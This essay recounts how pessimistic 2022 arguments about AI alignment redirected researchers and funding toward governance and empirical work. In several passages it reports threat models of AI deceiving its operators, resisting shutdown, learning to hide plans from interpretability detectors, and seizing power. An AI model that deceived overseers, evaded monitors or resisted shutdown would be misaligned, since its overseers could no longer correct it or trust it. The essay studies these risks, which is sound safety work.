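# How Pessimism About AI Alignment in 2022 Redirected Careers and Research Funding

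## Alignment research up to mid-2022 and the case that it would fail

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. In 2022 several of the researchers who had worked on it longest publicly argued that nobody would solve it in time. Over the next two years people and money moved from mathematical theory towards government policy, experiments on real models and the training of newcomers, and some people left the field. Pessimism was only one of the causes. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, along with a major funder of AI safety, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. To judge what effect the pessimism had, we first need to know the state of the field before those events and what the pessimists told people to do.

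### The field in early 2022

People who worked on AI safety in early 2022 did very different kinds of work. Some did agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and trust between agents are. Its practitioners want results that hold for powerful AI of any design. One of their long-standing problems is how to specify an agent that lets its operators switch it off but does not try to get itself switched off. Others did empirical safety research, which uses experiments on existing AI models, such as testing, interpreting or retraining them, to make them safer. For example, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, works on interpretability, which studies what the components of trained neural networks compute.

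AI governance covers the laws, standards, treaties and company practices that control how people build and use AI. One example of governance work would be brokering an agreement among the leading AI companies not to cut corners on safety. Field-building means recruiting, training and housing people who will work on AI safety. One field-building programme, MATS, places newcomers under established researchers and had roughly thirty fellows and six mentors in the summer of 2022.

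The field was small. One estimate from 2022 put it at about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical research such as governance. The estimator listed the organisations, estimated each one's safety staff from web pages, publications and correspondence, and added independent researchers. Readers immediately objected that the non-technical figure was too high, and one argued for about 55. The figures are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

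Charitable funding for alignment research came from very few donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gave smaller sums. In February 2022 the Future Fund joined them with money from the founders of FTX. AI companies such as Google's DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic funded their own safety teams. Some organisations depended heavily on one donor. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, more than two thirds of the total, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

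### MIRI and the theory of agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley founded the agent foundations programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky set up the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky later concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and by its own account MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities, including the rationality community, whose members gather on the web forum LessWrong. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

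The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) justifies the research by arguing that a superintelligent agent would have an incentive, by default, to take resources that people are using, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. The argument does not depend on human drives such as a lust for power, which there is no reason to expect in artificial agents because they would not share humanity's evolutionary history. MIRI bet that early theoretical work would make such systems easier to align when they came, a view repeated in a forum announcement headed *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*.

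Embedded agency is a good example of this theory. Textbook models of decision-making place the agent outside its environment. This fits a chess program well, because it receives positions and returns moves through a fixed channel, and nothing on the board can alter the program. But an AI that reasons about the real world is part of that world, since it runs on a computer in a building. It cannot hold a complete model of the world, because the model would have to contain itself. Other parts of the world can damage or rewrite it, and it can prove things about its own decisions.

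That last complication causes trouble even in a toy case. A program that knows its own source code must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, then makes the choice with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it finds a proof of the statement P, "if I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0". It then takes the five and gets 5 dollars, which makes the first half of P true. Since it never takes the ten, the second half is an if-then sentence with a false condition, which counts as true in standard logic, so P as a whole is true.

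The program can carry out this reasoning too, which means it can prove "if P has a proof, then P". By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove a sentence of that form can also prove P. So the silly proof exists, and a program that finds it first takes five dollars when it could have taken ten. The chess program could easily calculate what would happen if it moved the rook instead, but nobody has a generally accepted account of what "what would happen if" means for an agent that can prove things about itself.

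The worry is that if the simplest account of an agent inside its world breaks down this fast, people who build a powerful agent will not understand it, even though no one expects a real AI to make the banknote mistake. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) called clearing up such confusion "deconfusion". In 2020 MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed Cartesian frames, a framework in which the border between agent and environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. It remained unclear exactly how any of this work would lead to a safer machine.

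Theory was not MIRI's main focus by then. In 2017 it took on projects that it described as relying much more on hands-on programming. It kept the results private by default and appealed to software engineers to join. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later said the research that had most excited him was a search for practical foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of small automatic adjustments developers use to train today's neural networks.

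In December 2020 Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of his reasoning was that progress was too slow given how near artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be, and that with a deadline it was better to give up early and look for something else. MIRI reported that some of the project's staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the work and others were moving on to new experiments.

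With this admission, Soares gave up on the engineering-heavy programme from 2017, not on agent foundations. MIRI named Cartesian frames among its most interesting public work from the year of the admission, and it kept its agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022, though it did not try to enlarge it. A much larger change of strategy came in 2023. People were already leaving MIRI's main project for other work sixteen months before the first of the famous essays.

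### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay to LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Its first premise was that no one, including MIRI, had solved alignment or was about to. He argued that the schemes of Paul Christiano, a leading theorist who had earlier worked at OpenAI, were too complicated to work before somebody built a lethal system. Olah's interpretability research, he wrote, might at best produce a speculative warning that a model was planning to deceive its operators, and managers facing competition would find reasons to carry on. Caution at one company would not help much either, because a less careful rival would go ahead a year or so later.

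Yudkowsky then asked how anyone could stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival took it from roughly 0% to roughly 0%. He proposed measuring progress in "dignity", the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Moving from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does moving from 33% to 50%, where the odds go from 1:2 to 1:1, even though the chance of survival rises by a tenth of a percentage point in the first case and about seventeen points in the second.

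This scoring gives people a reason to keep working when the odds are terrible, because doubling the odds of survival adds one bit however low they are. The work is still less valuable at such odds, since the same bit adds less to the probability of survival than it would near 50%. By his own account, Yudkowsky's effort followed the probability. He had fought hardest when he put survival nearer 50%, had burned himself out to some degree in doing so, and was now taking time partly off and trying a little less hard.

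Yudkowsky's practical advice in the essay is mostly about conduct, and he does not tell researchers to change fields. He warns readers against adopting a false but comfortable assumption on the grounds that everything is lost without it, because people who do this once do it again and are soon planning for a world that does not exist. He also tells them not to lie to keep spirits up or gain resources, not to panic in public, and not to do anything unethical out of desperation, since it would not work anyway. He urges them to stay in touch with reality so that, if the gloomy model turns out to be wrong in some helpful way, somebody can use the opening.

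The date caused confusion, and the essay ends with a teasing exchange about whether it is an April Fool's joke. A commenter from MIRI, whose text Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, explained that only the title and that exchange were jokes and that the rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views. The commenter also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to share the outlook. MIRI's researchers differed on how large the risk was. When the commenter had surveyed them a year earlier, the five who replied put the risk of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies are few, and those who answered may not have been typical. The commenter added that pessimism at MIRI was not new. A newspaper had reported in 2014 that Soares gave a 5% chance that anyone would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. By this account, the main change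 in 2022 was that MIRI's leaders spoke more loudly and plainly.

Alignment researchers outside MIRI were generally less pessimistic. A colleague of Yudkowsky's remarked in the discussion that most people working full-time on alignment thought doom far less likely than Yudkowsky did. This was an impression, not a poll, but the colleague had no reason to understate how many people agreed with Yudkowsky. People who thought doom far less likely than he did could still be very worried. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from before these essays, Christiano discussed a risk of around 10% and agreed that many people who care about AI risk would put it higher.

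He also calculated there how much one additional person could help. If a well-prepared field could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and one more person could contribute a thousandth of that reduction, that person would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 20,000, which he called a good deal. This is an estimate of marginal value, the difference that one more person or dollar makes, and it can be high or low at any overall chance of success.

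Readers' comments under the April essay are early evidence of how pessimism affected people, and the evidence is mixed. One reader had concluded from the essay and a technical report that nobody knew what to do, and so decided to try to solve alignment. Another predicted that the essay would strongly demotivate some people. A third reasoned that if Yudkowsky and MIRI expected the outcome the essay predicted, he would too, because their thinking had always seemed good when he could check it. Information cascades start this way, with people adopting a view because others hold it, and the number of people who share the view then becomes weak evidence that it is true. The essay's popularity is a poor measure of how many readers it persuaded, since one person who voted for it put the chance of success at about 30% and said he disagreed with the piece.

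One commenter asked whether, if nearly all approaches were hopeless, people should give up, go to work for MIRI, or do something else. The lack of an answer had left people feeling abandoned. MIRI's reply quoted a November 2021 discussion in which someone had asked Yudkowsky almost the same question, how he would reallocate researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He first answered "I don't know," then said he would like to see closed machine learning projects, staffed by trustworthy people, that did not publish their results. The commenter's own, longer list included novel attempts at alignment, better ways to see inside models, teams able to run first-rate experiments if an idea worth testing turned up, and the recruitment of physicists and others with fresh perspectives. These suggestions would have sent people into empirical research and field-building as readily as into theory.

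Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument but objected to the slogan "dying with dignity", because he thought it made most people picture terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) takes its alternative slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which unlikely draws could still win the game, and play so as to be ready for them. Ladish thought this strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. The outs he listed included alignment strategies that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, and governance strategies that could give humanity more time.

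Ladish met the objection that card players know what is in the deck, whereas people in real life do not know all their outs. Someone convinced that only one remains may do real damage pursuing it. One commenter gave buying time as an example of an out for which it is easy to think of many bad plans. Ladish acknowledged the danger but thought having too few good plans was a bigger problem than having too many reckless ones. The day before, he had spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, and Ladish was unsure how large the effect was.

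### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

The April essay asserted that the situation was hopeless but did not argue it at length. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, made the argument in 43 numbered points. It claimed that researchers were not on course to achieve alignment in time and on the first attempt that counted. Yudkowsky would have been satisfied with an AI that could perform some huge engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

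Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the claim that alignment must work on the "first critical try." Engineers usually learn from failure, but a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. Waiting would not remove the problem, because computing hardware is everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He guessed that about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. The first developer would therefore have to use its AI for what he called a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AI. No weak, harmless system could do that, so the developer would have to align a very powerful one.

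Developers can only train a system safely while it is too weak to do great harm, so the good behaviour they instil has to carry over to conditions in which they could not have tested it. Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over but not its goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal can score perfectly on every training example, in which case training does not correct the goal. He cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection optimised people only for passing on their genes, yet they invented contraception once they became intelligent enough.

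He did not think inspecting networks would solve the problem. Nobody could detect a plan to kill people by reading the billions of numbers inside a network, and developers who trained a model until their detector found no bad thoughts would partly be training it to have bad thoughts that the detector missed. MIRI had also tried to work out how to build an AI that accepts correction, but had failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that permits its own shutdown. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because an agent told to fetch coffee, for example, cannot do so once it is shut down.

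Yudkowsky's last seven points concern the field itself and bear most directly on careers and funding. He argued that researchers picked problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that the field could not recognise real progress. He expected a billion dollars in funding to produce mostly noise. He thought paying famous scientists $5 million apiece to switch to alignment would not help either, because neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad. He had a little more hope for large rewards paid after the fact for good work. He advised individuals to become cynical veterans at once, without waiting for failures to teach them, and to look for the holes in their own plans. He wrote that there was no overall plan for survival, and that a world that was going to survive would have had one decades ago.

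A funder who believed all this would have had grounds to stop paying for most existing research, but it would have been much less clear what to fund instead. *AGI Ruin* gives little attention to governance. It argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that it might do so abruptly. He also thought that many projects presented as helping did not address the key difficulties, that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision, and that it was a mistake to pretend otherwise.

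Christiano's main objection was that Yudkowsky treated "you must get it right on the first critical try" as if it meant "you cannot learn anything useful from experiments before then". Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, arguing that researchers could build and study small models of alignment failures, including deception. But he saw nothing that would force companies to solve the problem before going ahead, because an unaligned system can still make a profitable product. In his view, this made the institutional problem much worse and the scientific problem only somewhat worse.

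He also expected AI systems to become more capable gradually, with developers continuing to train them along the way, so alignment would never have to survive a single jump from weak to overwhelmingly strong systems. He thought AI would be useful for research, including alignment research, well before it could overpower humanity, so no single act would need to be pivotal. He found evolution a weak analogy for AI training because nobody was steering it. He considered animal breeding a closer one, and thought that people carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely have turned out friendly across the range of present human behaviour.

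Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what MIRI's failures proved. Yudkowsky was confident that alignment is so hard largely because of his own experience of working on it. Christiano replied that society as a whole had spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. Its failure to find a formula for a correctable agent was therefore weak evidence that none exists. This seems right, though a small group's lack of success over some years does show that a problem is not easy. It does not show whether the problem is very hard or impossible in the time available. Soares had also been unable to tell which when he reported the failure of the 2017 programme.

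Christiano warned that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument, so his post is better evidence of where he and Yudkowsky disagreed than of who was right. A later reviewer of the post judged that most people working on the problem had been, and still were, closer to Christiano's views than to Yudkowsky's. In June 2022 Christiano also had more faith in governments than Yudkowsky did, which may surprise readers who know the later history. He thought ordinary policy influence was more promising than a pivotal act, and he put the chance of unusually strong restrictions on AI well above the chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

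### Soares on the plans of 2022

The following month Soares published an essay that went through the field's research plans and asked whether each addressed what he considered the hard part of alignment. He called this the "sharp left turn", the moment when an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training and its alignment fails to generalise with them. He wrote most of the essay as imaginary conversations with named researchers. He had checked only a few of these with the researchers themselves, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

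Soares objected that most of the plans presuppose a solution. One proposal was to train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it is plotting anything. But keeping a system truthful through the turn means keeping it pointed at a chosen goal, and nobody could do that even for a goal as simple as making diamonds. Another proposal was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares feared that the second system would become unable to read the first one's concepts, just as brain scans good enough to decode an ape's vision would be of little use for reading a topologist's mind. If the second system did keep pace, it would have gone through the turn itself, so its honesty would be in doubt for the same reason.

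Some people proposed to train AI carefully and see what happened. Soares replied that much of a capable AI's power might not come from training at all. Modern humans owe most of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. If an AI gains ability in a similar way, most of its growth happens outside the training that was supposed to improve its goals along with its skills. Soares granted that someone could reasonably doubt the sharp left turn would happen, but he did not count that doubt as a plan for surviving it.

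Soares endorsed interpretability without reservation and wanted more of it, but doubted that it would be enough by itself. He thought John Wentworth, an independent researcher looking for a common mathematical form that concepts take in any mind, was aiming at the real problem, though he expected the work to fail. He put Wentworth and a few theorists whom MIRI supported, including Garrabrant, in a small group of people attacking the hard part. He guessed that their kind of work would need a century at the pace of the previous decade, but that fifty people might find something that three to six had not.

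This makes the essay weak support for the view that the pessimists talked people out of theory. Soares called the problem "normally hard", said that very little effort was going into it, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". He wanted a wider range of direct attempts, with two hundred people working on a hundred or so largely unrelated research agendas, and much of the work he singled out for praise was conceptual. Someone who followed his advice literally in the summer of 2022 would have gone into agent foundations, ambitious interpretability, or a new approach of their own, though his pessimism alone might have led people into any field.

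Soares was more pessimistic about politics than about mathematics. The essay presents Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, as an advocate of agreements between AI companies and of government regulation. Soares answered that the chance of an agreement between the companies had passed in late 2015, and that global regulation was not feasible. He advised anyone who disagreed about regulation to practise first on pandemic preparedness, since the world had just been warned of the need for it. Even if governments did regulate AI, he expected it to help too little, because officials would be unable to tell real solutions from bad ones and the cost of building an unaligned AI was falling every year. He still endorsed the attempts, and he admitted that an alliance of AI developers, if somebody could form one, would relieve much of the time pressure on technical research.

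## The argument for buying time instead of doing technical research

On 5 November 2022 Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez, three newcomers to the field, published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong. They argued that many of the people working directly on the alignment problem should stop and work on buying time instead, which meant delaying dangerous AI so that safety research has longer to succeed. Four months earlier, Soares had asked for many more people to work on the problem directly.

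FTX filed for bankruptcy six days after the post appeared, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 25 days after it, so neither event can have prompted it. The follow-up, *Ways to buy time* (2022), came out the next week with a note that it was written before the FTX crisis and that its points still seemed valid. The two posts are therefore good evidence of how people who expected alignment to fail were changing their plans before funding and the public mood changed.

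### The case for switching

A few months earlier, Larsen and his co-authors had nearly always told technically able people to work on core alignment problems, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction. When they changed their minds, they believed that somebody would probably build AGI within 5 to 15 years, that current approaches to aligning it would probably fail, and that past efforts to slow AI development could have been much more ambitious.

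Their main argument was that a researcher who works on alignment for a year adds one researcher-year, whereas someone who delays AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year. They thought a year gained just before AGI arrives would be especially valuable because the field would be larger, and researchers would know what kind of system they had to align and could use near-AGI systems as research assistants. A year of research with such assistants, they thought, might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022.

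The advice also depended on a claim about talent. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers were worth more than 50 to 100 times the median one, and that people differed less in their ability to buy time. If so, a median researcher could do more good by buying time for the best ones than by continuing with research. They expected a typical MATS fellow to be able to write a persuasive experimental paper or organise a good conference, but not to come up with a new research agenda.

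To follow this advice, people have to know how they rank as researchers. The authors believed that 6 to 12 months of trying often showed whether someone had a reasonable chance of becoming a top researcher. They also admitted that people get poor feedback in alignment research, and that it was extremely hard to tell which of the best tenth of junior researchers would be exceptional. If one exceptional researcher is worth a hundred median ones, mistakenly moving that person out of technical research cancels the gain from a great many correct moves. The proposal did leave some room for error, because half of all researchers would have stayed in technical work.

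The authors estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and they wanted to cut this to about 50% and have the other half buy time. If there were 300 technical researchers, about 90 would have had to switch. Among people competent at field-building, they wanted 30% to buy time instead of about 10%. By their rough calculation, each hour a researcher spent buying time gained 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They were still revising the calculation and did not publish the workings, so it shows how big an advantage they had in mind but is little evidence for it.

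Someone could accept all of *AGI Ruin* and still reject the advice to buy time, because the argument depends on more than pessimism about alignment. Extra research time helps little if current approaches are about to succeed or if nobody could ever solve the problem. The case for delay is strongest when the problem is hard but the best researchers could solve it with more time. It also requires that people can bring about a delay, which Yudkowsky and Soares mostly doubted.

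### What counted as buying time

*Ways to buy time* lists seven kinds of work, all aimed at AI companies and machine learning researchers, and none involving government lobbying. The authors acknowledged having little governance experience, and they thought the date of AGI depended largely on how worried the leading companies were and whether those companies had practical steps to take. They prioritized talking with the people building AGI, demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, and holding events where safety researchers and AI developers could meet. They also wanted an accessible version of *AGI Ruin* to hand out.

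One of their favourite examples was a project led by Beth Barnes to develop tests for dangerous models. They imagined a company asking Barnes's team to test a model it was about to release. The tests show that the model deceives people in certain situations, so the company delays the release and works with the team to improve the model. Another example was a paper on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI agent appeared to have learned one goal but had learned another. Safety theorists had predicted this kind of failure, and the authors hoped a concrete case would persuade developers who found the theory vague. They also praised a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI and to help it instead.

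Much of this is empirical safety research described as buying time. One researcher who commented on the post estimated that, on such a broad definition, close to half of the alignment community was already buying time, whereas Larsen and colleagues had estimated 20%. Anyone who later tried to measure a move into buying time could find a large one or almost none, depending on the definition.

The same researcher objected to the list of skills said to suit people to buying time. The list included designing experiments, building on other people's ideas and experience of ordinary machine learning research, which together describe a good experimenter. The researcher thought it would be pretty bad if the strongest experimenters left alignment research, since the field would need them to implement the theorists' ideas. This objection is weaker where buying time means running experiments on models,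 because experimenters who switch still do similar work, but it applies fully to those who leave to do outreach or organise events.

Other readers thought the authors had overlooked an existing field. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote that the post read like AI governance and AI strategy "reinvented under a different name", and doubted that the people it persuaded to switch would be good at the work. A commenter called Mau pointed out that competition law might forbid some agreements between AI companies, so governments would have to change the law or how they enforced it. Mau also worried that technical people were dismissing government action because they knew about government only from the news. Within a year, two of the three authors were trying to influence the US Congress.

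### Three hundred researchers against thirty thousand

Wasil also published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their careers and donations. The next day a reader called Linch objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people trying to advance AI. By Linch's naive estimate, work on delay would therefore be 100 times less efficient than work on alignment, and only people 100 times better at delay than at research should switch.

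The factor of 100 is easy to reproduce. Suppose that AGI is ten years away and that all 300 alignment researchers contribute equally. A researcher who switches to buying time removes 1/300 of the field's work, and must delay AGI by about 12 days for the other 299 to make up the loss. Now suppose that the 30,000 people advancing AI also contribute equally, and that a decade of persuasion takes one of them out of the field for the whole decade. This slows progress by 1/30,000 and delays AGI by about three hours, roughly 1/100 of the delay needed.

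A commenter replied that the number of people advancing AI cancels out, because an average researcher breaks even by gaining 0.3% of the time spent. This is correct about the target of 12 days, but that target may well be harder to reach when more people are building AI, since each of them has a stake in continuing.

Linch's figure assumes that someone who buys time can offset only one average developer. This is probably too pessimistic, because a few companies lead the field and a few people in each decide what to train and when. A manager who postpones a major training run by two weeks may delay that company by more than the 12 days. But the delay counts in full only if the company's rivals are at least that far behind or also slow down. Someone who thinks these conditions can be met has a reasonable answer to Linch, but that answer depends on access to particular decision-makers, which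 90 researchers could not all have had.

The calculation also treats every day of delay as equally useful. Mau objected that time gained just before AGI is much more valuable than time gained earlier, and that a slogan about buying time hides the difference. The authors had already made this distinction, but Mau concluded from it that careful companies that slow down now may use up the lead they would need to pause later, when a pause would help most. Standards and regulations prepared in advance and applied shortly before AGI do not have this drawback.

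Larsen and colleagues had considered a similar worry, that slowing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could let a less careful developer reach AGI first. Larsen called it the strongest argument against buying time. The authors' best guess was that these companies were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. They accepted some risk that a less careful developer would get there first because they thought most of the danger came from nobody having a solution to alignment. A reader with more hope for existing alignment methods would have less reason to accept that risk.

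### Whom to persuade, and at what risk

Linch's arithmetic allows for work on delay that achieves little, but not for work that does harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected most work on delay to do harm. He thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the advice to buy time, although he saw it as one of the best options for himself. In his experience, telling people that AGI would be powerful and dangerous mostly made them want to help build it. He also feared that a community devoted to political advocacy would be tempted to exaggerate and would stop thinking clearly, and that researchers writing papers to win over machine learning experts had already distorted the arguments they were trying to spread.

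Habryka described his comment as a quick rant and gave few cases, so it is hard to know how often these things happen. *Ways to buy time* still agreed with many of his concerns and told readers to understand them deeply before trying any of the riskier work. It suggested that one or two very competent teams would be enough to organise events between companies, and recommended that larger numbers of people work on projects with little potential for harm, such as demonstrating failures in existing models.

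John Wentworth, who had supervised Larsen that summer, later debated the proposal with him while Wasil moderated. Wentworth mainly objected that the proposal did not name the people who had to act. He compared it to selling software to hospitals, where a sensible seller would find out who decides on purchases at each hospital and approach them instead of advertising in medical magazines. Wentworth thought 80% of the value of buying time lay in identifying which people had to make which decisions, and he saw little sign that its supporters were doing this. He considered persuading random employees a poor use of effort, but did not say it was harmful.

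Larsen agreed with most of this, but said that good decisions by leaders mattered so much that it was worth trying to influence them even indirectly. He believed OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, few enough for good arguments to spread among them. He imagined a junior employee who notices during a training run that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman, stops the run and takes the evidence to the company's leaders, who warn DeepMind. Both companies then pause and use their existing models to work on alignment.

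Wentworth replied that organisations with more than about a hundred people almost never behave sensibly, even when their staff do. If a company rewards teams for releasing products that pass a safety test, the teams will learn to pass the test. He was more hopeful about simple requests, such as not publishing new advances, because anyone can see whether a company has broken such a promise. By the end, Larsen was aiming to turn a whole company into an organisation that thinks sanely about the risk, which he conceded the original post had not said. This is much more demanding than giving talks and writing papers, and it suits far fewer than half the people in a research field.

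### Katja Grace on slowing down AI

On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace, head of the research group AI Impacts, published a broader defence of delay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) objected that people worried about extinction had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence, an extraordinarily ambitious project, yet had dismissed slowing AI down as too hard with little thought. The essay appeared three weeks after ChatGPT, but she had been arguing about the subject for many months, so the release cannot explain her interest.

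Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists once agreed to halt some experiments on recombinant DNA, and countries have largely avoided cloning people even though they never made an explicit agreement to do so. These cases are good evidence that people can stop a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of them involved rivals who each hoped for a decisive military advantage.

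She addressed that rivalry with a game. Two players each have something worth 10 units and can give up 1 unit to build AI. If only one builds, that player takes the other's 10 units. But if either builds, there is some chance of doom, in which case both lose their 10 units. One player's average result depends on the chance of doom as follows.

| What the players do | No chance of doom | 50% chance | Certain doom |
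|---|---|---|---|
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With Grace's payoffs, if the chance of doom is below 45%, you should build no matter what your rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, you should copy your rival, because building alone is worse for you than if neither of you builds, but holding back alone is worse than if you both build. Above 90%, you should never build. Grace said she had made up the numbers, so the exact thresholds aren't meaningful, but the game does show that the more pessimistic people are about alignment, the less reason they have to race.

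For restraint to work, the rival has to be pessimistic too. Grace thought that convincing people was easier than her colleagues assumed, and noted that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. But in her game, a player who believed that figure would still race. Real extinction would be far worse than a loss of 10 units, so building alone would stop being worthwhile at a much lower chance of doom than 45%. The 90% threshold would stay the same, because once a rival is building, doom is equally likely whatever you do. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to slowing down on different grounds. He argued that a pause could make an AI takeover easier, because computing power would keep improving in the meantime and developers could then make a sudden leap.

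Grace's first guess was that people should probably try some ways of slowing AI, though she did not claim to know that any particular one would work. She asked her colleagues to think properly before ruling out the idea.

### From argument to careers

Trevor Levin reversed his career advice in the same way as the three authors, but later. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) urged effective altruists to try technical work before anything else. He estimated that only 100 to 200 people were doing it full-time, and he was about 70% confident that more than half of early-career effective altruists should try it. He argued that people could be surprisingly good at things they had never attempted, so they should start with whatever would do the most good if they excelled at it, and move on only when they had good evidence that it did not suit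 them. If technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, even a tiny contribution to it does more good than a policy contribution ten times the size.

In May 2023 Levin added a note withdrawing the conclusion. He now thought most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional research talent or were a very strong fit for something else. He still endorsed much of the reasoning, including the rule of starting with the most important thing, but governance now seemed more tractable to him than it had before, and alignment research less tractable. His lower estimate for alignment research is an example of the pessimism that spread in 2022. He reported his higher estimate for governance half a year after ChatGPT's release, when politicians had begun to take an interest in AI. He did not say which change mattered more,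 and he did not mention money.

Some career advisers continued to support technical work. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, still describes it in its guide *AI safety technical research* as possibly the most valuable career for someone it suits.

Larsen kept doing technical research for a time after publishing the case for leaving it, which was consistent with his view that people with promise should stay. MATS's *Thomas Larsen* describes how he trained under Wentworth in the summer of 2022 and under Soares in the winter 2023 programme, then continued his research at MIRI. He credits MATS with giving him a view of which parts of alignment matter, and says that without it he would have kept teaching himself a branch of mathematical theory because he liked maths.

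*Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced in August 2023 an advocacy organisation that aimed to give the US government a "stop button for AI". The centre had drafted a law to create a federal authority with the power to license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware that runs them and shut down their development in an emergency. The law would also have made developers strictly liable for extreme harm. According to the announcement, preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to block unsafe AI development for several years. This was still an argument for buying time, but it now depended on decisions by legislators instead of company staff. The centre also wanted to use the political energy of 2023 while it lasted, so that year's events, as well as Larsen's earlier beliefs, influenced his move.

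Those events matter more in Wasil's story. He was a doctoral student studying technology and mental health before he turned to AI safety, so he was not a technical researcher who gave up. In March 2023 he began governance work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, Wasil recalls under the pen name Orpheus that he asked 10 to 20 governance specialists about approaching Congress and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Most thought this outreach was important and neglected, though one prominent specialist told him not to go.

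Wasil went anyway, and in May and June 2023 he had about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers. Many were eager for someone to explain AI to them, and fewer than he expected dismissed talk of extinction. He doubted he could have arranged so many meetings on any other subject. About a tenth of the offices were seriously interested in working on legislation, and he counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help. He judged the meetings a success but warned that staffers are polite to everyone. His account is stronger evidence that policy work had become attractive than that it was changing laws.

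Jimenez had led programmes at American and Indian universities to bring students into AI safety, and the Center for AI Policy's *Olivia Jimenez* records a later move into AI policy in industry and government. She then worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to IFP's *Olivia Jimenez*. Thomas Woodside left machine learning safety research for a fellowship at a Washington policy centre, according to CSET's *Thomas Woodside*. These short biographies don't include reasons for the moves, so we can't tell from them whether pessimism was the cause. Of the post's three authors, only Larsen clearly left technical research for policy.

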